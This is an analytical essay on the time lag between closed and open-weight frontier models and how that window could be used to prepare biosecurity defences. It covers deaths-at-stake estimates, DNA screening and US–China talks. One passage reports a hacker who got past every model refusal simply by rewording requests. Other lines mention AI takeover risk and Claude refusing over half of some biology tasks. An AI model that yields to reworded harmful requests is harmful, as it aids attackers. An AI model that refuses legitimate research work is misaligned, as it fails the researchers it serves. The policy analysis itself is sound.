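If a frontier model stays ahead of open-weight models for seven to nine months, governments and companies have time to buy protective equipment, test what the model can do and tighten its safeguards. They don't have time to pass a major law, build a surveillance network or invent a new kind of vaccine. The delay can save lives even if nobody finishes a new defence, because fewer dangerous people can use the capability freely during those months.

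### Calculating the preparation window

The preparation window closes when people can use a dangerous biological skill without safeguards, so its length depends on who those people are. For a given kind of user, it is

W = F + H − S,

where F is the forward-looking lag, H is the extra time until that user can run the open-weight model, and S is how long the user could already get the same help from a closed model with weak safeguards. If the safeguards never worked, the window is zero.

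Values of 4, 7 and 10 months cover the plausible range for F. Four months is Epoch AI's average for early 2026, a backward-looking measure that counts near matches as matches. Seven is the low end of the leads that o1, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro held. Ten is the high end of the lags that *How far behind are open models?* found on private tests. In biology, four months suits routine laboratory methods, while seven and ten suit rare specialist knowledge.

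H depends mainly on hardware. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, would fill the memory of 44 Nvidia RTX 5090s, top gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. Renting is much easier. Two servers, each with eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips, have enough memory. If each chip rents for, say, $3 an hour, the two servers cost $48 an hour, or about $8,000 for a week of continuous use. A group that can equip a laboratory can probably afford that.

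Removing the model's refusals adds little to the wait. Other people have already posted thousands of open-weight models without safeguards on the sharing site Hugging Face, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

Someone who wants to run a model at home has to wait for a smaller one to match the frontier model's performance. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a single gaming graphics card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. A Qwen3 model with about 30 billion parameters scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in July 2025, one point more than o1, which was then nearly eight months old. Epoch AI cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models to benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

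The wait may have grown since then, because the best open-weight models have become much larger. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecast that one RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. CAISI had matched GLM-5.2 to a closed model six months older, so the wait would be about two years from the closed model's release. This is one practitioner's forecast, and falling costs could shorten the wait. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of five to ten each year.

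S is the hardest part to estimate, since safeguards can look stronger than they are. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten requests in total, and the hacker got past every refusal by rewording the request. Filters for biology may work better, because few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to make a pandemic virus, whereas security professionals ask for working attacks every day.

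The table gives the window in months. The weak-safeguards column assumes that users could get around the closed model's filters for the last three months before the weights came out.

| Forward-looking lag | Rented servers | Rented servers, weak safeguards | One gaming card, 2025 finding | One gaming card, Osman's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 6 to 12 | 22 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 | 7 to 12 | 25 |
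| 10 | 10 | 7 | 10 to 12 | 28 |

Epoch AI counts its 6 to 12 months from the closed model's release, so that figure already includes the open-weight lag. Osman's 18 months are in addition to the lag.

Planners should use the delay figures for rented servers, because a cost of a few thousand dollars won't stop a determined group. The longer delay for home users still matters because it limits how many people can try.

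Preparation can also start before the window opens. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the window an "adaptation buffer" and describes two ways to lengthen it, which are to delay the spread of the capability or to forecast it earlier. OpenAI gave such a forecast in February 2025, when it wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. The first open-weight model to outscore GPT-5 on the ECI came out almost 14 months after that warning and just over eight months after GPT-5 itself, so the warning gave anyone who acted on it more than five extra months.

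### How long defences take

Past cases show roughly how long governments and companies need. The last column assumes that work starts when the closed model appears and that the window is seven months.

| Defence | Past case | Time taken | Time left when the window closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | Chinese factories raised daily output about twelvefold in February 2020 | 1 month | none |
| Pathogen surveillance | The US began a national wastewater system in September 2020 and put its data online in February 2022 | 17 months | 10 months |
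| DNA synthesis screening | A US executive order of October 2023 led to rules due to apply from April 2025 | 18 months | 11 months |
| Legislation | The EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024 | 39 months | 32 months |

Screening went worse than the table suggests, because the government spent 18 months on it and still did not have it in place. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a sequence belongs to a dangerous virus and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. President Biden ordered federal rules on this, and officials published them six months later, but they covered only buyers with federal research money. Nine days after the rules were due to apply, President Trump told officials to revise or replace them within 90 days, and the officials missed that deadline.

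Masks are the most encouraging case, but China already had the factories, and they mostly made simple surgical masks. The respirators that protect hospital staff from an airborne virus are harder to make. Buying them in advance avoids this problem, and seven months is enough to sign contracts and take the first deliveries.

The delay can't produce a vaccine against an unknown virus, because developers need to identify the virus first. In 2021 the G7 countries and CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine research, backed a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. For COVID-19 it took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genome to the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine. Governments can use the delay to fund spare factory capacity, standing trial networks and research on virus families, but all of these take years to build up.

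Seven months is enough time for measures that need only money or a decision. Hospitals can fill their stockpiles, DNA companies can screen orders voluntarily, and developers of closed models can fix holes in their filters. Evaluators can run the standard biology tests on a new open-weight model within days. Seven months is barely enough for a proper laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues.

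For biosecurity, Toner suggests synthesis screening, broad vaccines and antivirals, stockpiles of protective equipment, and better disease monitoring, but offers the list as a non-expert's sketch. Only the stockpiles could be largely complete within a delay of some months.

### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths at stake

In 2025 the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that if companies published the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, about 100,000 more people would die each year in expectation than if such models existed only behind high-quality safeguards. The estimate is very uncertain.

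Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. Greenblatt thinks open weights would raise the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about a third of a point, or some chance of a much worse pandemic. Greenblatt does stress that rare, extreme pandemics account for much of the total deaths from pandemics.

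The most important unknown is how many people with at least some competence would attempt biological misuse. Greenblatt worries that a few widely reported incidents might increase that number by inspiring imitators, as happens with mass shootings in the United States.

If the estimate is right, the value of a delay is simple to calculate:

deaths avoided = annual expected deaths × months of delay / 12.

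| Delay | At 30,000 expected deaths a year | At 100,000 expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 10,000 | 33,000 |
| 7 months | 17,500 | 58,000 |
| 10 months | 25,000 | 83,000 |

These are averages over very different outcomes. If the risk is one COVID-scale pandemic every 300 years, a seven-month delay has about a 1 in 500 chance of preventing one, and otherwise saves nobody. The average is still large because preventing one would save tens of millions of people.

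The value shrinks in proportion if any of the assumptions is too strong. For example, if there is only a 35% chance that a model has reached the dangerous level, and closed safeguards stop only half of the misuse that open weights would allow, the 58,000 falls to about 10,000.

Greenblatt doesn't conclude that companies should keep such models closed. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies retrain a model freely and study its internal workings. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt thinks both effects reduce the danger of AI systems escaping human control. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, so even a small reduction could outweigh 100,000 deaths a year.

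A delay of seven months would postpone those benefits too, so by Greenblatt's own weighing it could do more harm than good. But Greenblatt calls the benefit uncertain and doesn't campaign for open releases at this level, describing them as a large "tax in blood". One reader objected that safety researchers had hardly used the full weights of DeepSeek-R1 and V3 and preferred much smaller models. If so, delaying only the largest models would do little harm to safety research.

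Greenblatt would also oppose open release if outside researchers had better access to closed models, since that would remove much of the case for open ones. He would also consider open release too dangerous if models could greatly speed up AI research, copy themselves without help or accelerate the design of new biological weapons. The argument for accepting the deaths therefore applies only up to a certain level of capability, which models could soon exceed.

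### Whether a short delay is worth having

A persistent lag delays each new level of capability. If three successive levels each added 100,000 expected deaths a year, a seven-month lag would avoid about 58,000 deaths at each level, or 175,000 in all. The annual toll would still eventually reach 300,000 unless defences had improved by then.

Defenders also get a warning with each new closed model. While a model is closed, its developer can test how much it helps people misuse biology and tell governments what capabilities criminals will soon be able to download. But governments don't always act on these warnings. The US government ordered its DNA screening rules replaced in the same month that Anthropic put its stronger biological safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

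Many specialists would put the effort into defence instead. Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world where everyone has one at home. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling who has a capability becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and urges governments to also work on reducing the harm once a capability has spread.

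Uren writes about cyberattacks, but the objection is stronger in biology. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks, whereas every biological defence in the table except masks took at least 17 months. Toner, who favours using the buffer, accepts that it may be too short, especially if fast progress brings several new threats at once.

The delay can still help if a defence isn't ready when it ends. If a screening rule takes 18 months and there is no lag, people have open access to the model for 18 months before the rule applies. A seven-month lag cuts that to 11 months. Each month of delay helps most while defences are unfinished, because the same model can do less damage once they are in place. The critics are right that nobody should expect to be safe by the end of the delay, but that is a reason to start on defences earlier rather than give up the delay.

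Few people in this debate want only one of the two approaches. Özcan and colleagues write that preparation must reinforce efforts to govern AI, not replace them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that safeguards will sometimes fail, and therefore calls for societies that can absorb the damage and recover from it. Toner opposes an indefinite effort to stop dangerous models from spreading but supports limited steps to delay it.

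### Whether dangerous models are already downloadable

If open-weight models have already reached the level of capability that matters for misuse, a delay in reaching higher levels cannot protect against it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. On a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting, the open-weight model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 did about as well, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

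Similarly, Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that o3, in skilled hands, could substantially help with such weapons. An open-weight model passed o3 on the ECI in January 2026. If general scores are a fair guide to biological capability, there is about a one in three chance that the first window closed then.

That still leaves a two in three chance that it didn't, and the laboratory trials of mid-2025 models found no clear benefit for novices. Greenblatt expects the toll to rise as models let more amateurs succeed, and to rise much further once models can help design new pathogens. A delay in reaching those later levels could be worth more than the one already lost.

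Developers can also justify each new release by claiming that the capability is already public. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as harmful as possible before deciding whether to publish it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that this training improved the model most in biology but left it below o3 on average. OpenAI concluded that the release might add some new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, and published the weights.

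In their article on whether open-weight models can be safe, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that this standard shifts as better models are released. If ten models in a row each score two points above the best one available at the time, none of them adds much, but together they add 20 points. A fixed threshold avoids this problem. OpenAI itself warned that even small open models might eventually reach the level at which it adds special safeguards to its own models.

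### Laboratory skill and materials

Some critics think the spread of AI models matters less than the difficulty of the laboratory work. An attacker has to obtain materials, grow a virus, keep it stable and spread it, and a chatbot can do none of that. The laboratory trials so far support this view. If laboratory skill is the real limit, Greenblatt's estimate is too high and a delay is worth less.

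But the trials don't rule out a moderate effect, and they used models that are now well over a year old. Better models could make the skill easier to acquire, for instance by spotting mistakes in photographs of an experiment.

If materials are the limit, governments should control access to them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear controls are at least partly enforceable because every bomb needs enriched uranium. Custom DNA is the nearest equivalent in biology, but it is a weaker point of control. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese specialists, Michael O'Hanlon notes that biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive buildings that make nuclear sites easy to find. He still sees promise in screening people who want to use advanced DNA synthesis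 tools.

A seven-month delay in the spread of advice gives DNA companies seven more months to tighten their checks, which work against attackers who use any model or none.

### Costs to defenders and researchers

Restrictions also affect the people who develop vaccines and treatments. Claude models have refused more than half of the tasks in some biology tests. A biologist who keeps getting refusals has a good reason to switch to an open-weight model, and a laboratory in a poor country may have no affordable alternative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists research and commercial benefits for such users among the main advantages of open weights.

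Toner expects controls on an AI capability to become more invasive and less effective if governments try to maintain them for years. Toner notes that the frontier gets more expensive to reach over time, while any fixed level of capability gets cheaper. A capability that first requires a huge data centre may run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. To keep it from spreading, officials would have to watch a few companies at first, then many companies, and eventually ordinary computers.

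These objections apply most strongly to broad and permanent controls. Delaying access to a model's most dangerous biological skills by some months does much less harm, especially if verified researchers can use the closed version without the strictest filters. Developers would need to vet researchers quickly, because if approval takes four months and the lag is also four months, honest researchers get the capability no sooner than criminals do.

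### Agreeing rules with Chinese developers and the state

Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, so their release decisions largely determine when the delay ends. The US and Chinese governments have discussed AI risks throughout 2026 but have announced no rules about publishing weights.

The talks began with a similar purpose. In May, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported plans for a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. The two sides held their first AI dialogue in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). At that month's summit in Washington, they agreed to hold more meetings and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz,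 2026) notes that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw value in the new working groups.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, the main AI result that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described was an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Just over six months had passed since the May announcement, almost a whole seven-month window, without a published rule on biological misuse.

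One difficulty is that nobody is clearly in charge in either the US or China. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that authority and expertise in model testing often belong to different officials. In the US, no single agency owns release decisions, and the evaluation process begun by a June 2026 executive order is voluntary and focuses on cyber risks. China has a similar problem.

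The scope of the talks is also in dispute. MacCarthy and Schonander propose a modest exchange of technical practices that leaves out export controls and open-source policy (*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). This would avoid the two governments' worst disputes, but it would also leave out the decision to release a model's weights, which ends the preparation window. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the talks should next address what developers must do before they release a system.

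In the Brookings essays, Kyle Chan proposes shared limits on models' chemical and biological output, so that criminals can't pick whichever country's models are less strict. Users could strip such limits from an open-weight model, so an agreement also has to cover testing before publication or the knowledge that goes into the model.

Removing the knowledge is possible in principle. *The Open-Weight Problem* describes experiments in which researchers filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models scored close to chance on tests of that knowledge. Their scores stayed well below those of unfiltered models even after further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material. Filtering increased the computing required by less than 1%.

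Filtering has a serious gap, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user supplies, for example through a search tool. No defence in the experiments withstood retraining combined with supplied documents. Kimi K3 is also about 400 times larger than the test models, and a larger model may piece together more from the data that remains. Filtering must happen before the main training, so an agreement reached today would affect only future generations of models. Filtering would still be a small request to make of Chinese developers, and Greenblatt supports it even while defending open releases.

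On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a risk policy that requires one approval to run a model on its own servers and another to release the model's weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) says the conditions can restrict the release of weights. DeepSeek will compare each new model with the best open-weight model and with leading closed ones. The comparison with the best open-weight model could allow the same gradual rise as OpenAI's test did, unless DeepSeek combines it with a fixed limit.

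Two approvals make a staged release possible. A company could offer a model on its own servers for three months, watch how people use it, run biology tests and then publish the weights. If every developer near the frontier did this, open-weight models would reach each capability level three months later. At Greenblatt's rate, that would avoid about 25,000 expected deaths per level. If DeepSeek waited but Moonshot released the weights of an equally capable model, the benefit would be close to zero.

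Only the Chinese government could make every Chinese developer wait. According to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), it hasn't settled how to balance openness against control. In a July speech, Xi praised open source but also called for AI to stay secure and controllable, and Webster warns against reading the praise alone as permission to release anything. Beijing has its own reason to test models for biological skills, because an attack with a Chinese open-weight model could harm China as much as any other country. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
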